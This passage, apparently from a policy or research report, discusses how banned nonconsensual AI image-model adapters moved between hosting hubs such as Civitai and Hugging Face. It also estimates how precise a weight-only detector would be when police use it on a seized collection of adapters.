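Uploaders can also avoid screening by moving to another hub. Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, citing pressure from payment processors and new legislation, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how users organised to save the banned models and uploaded them again to Hugging Face. Heavy regulation can also drive a hub out of a country. Civitai blocked British visitors in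 July 2025, and its notice, copied in the forum thread *Civitai, a popular platform for hosting AI-generated images and a model repository*, blamed the cost of complying with the Online Safety Act. Screening by a single hub would therefore mostly move adapters to other hubs, unless hubs shared lists that could still identify banned adapters after their files were rewritten.

Investigators have an easier task than hubs. Africa and colleagues point out that a weight-only detector could be used where adapters have no description, for example in private exchanges. If police seized 1,000 adapters, 300 of them made for abuse, a detector that caught all 300 and wrongly flagged 5.8% of the rest would produce about 41 false flags. Its precision would be 88%, compared with 15% on the hub, because harmful adapters are much more common in the seized collection. An authorised examiner would still have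 to confirm each flagged adapter.
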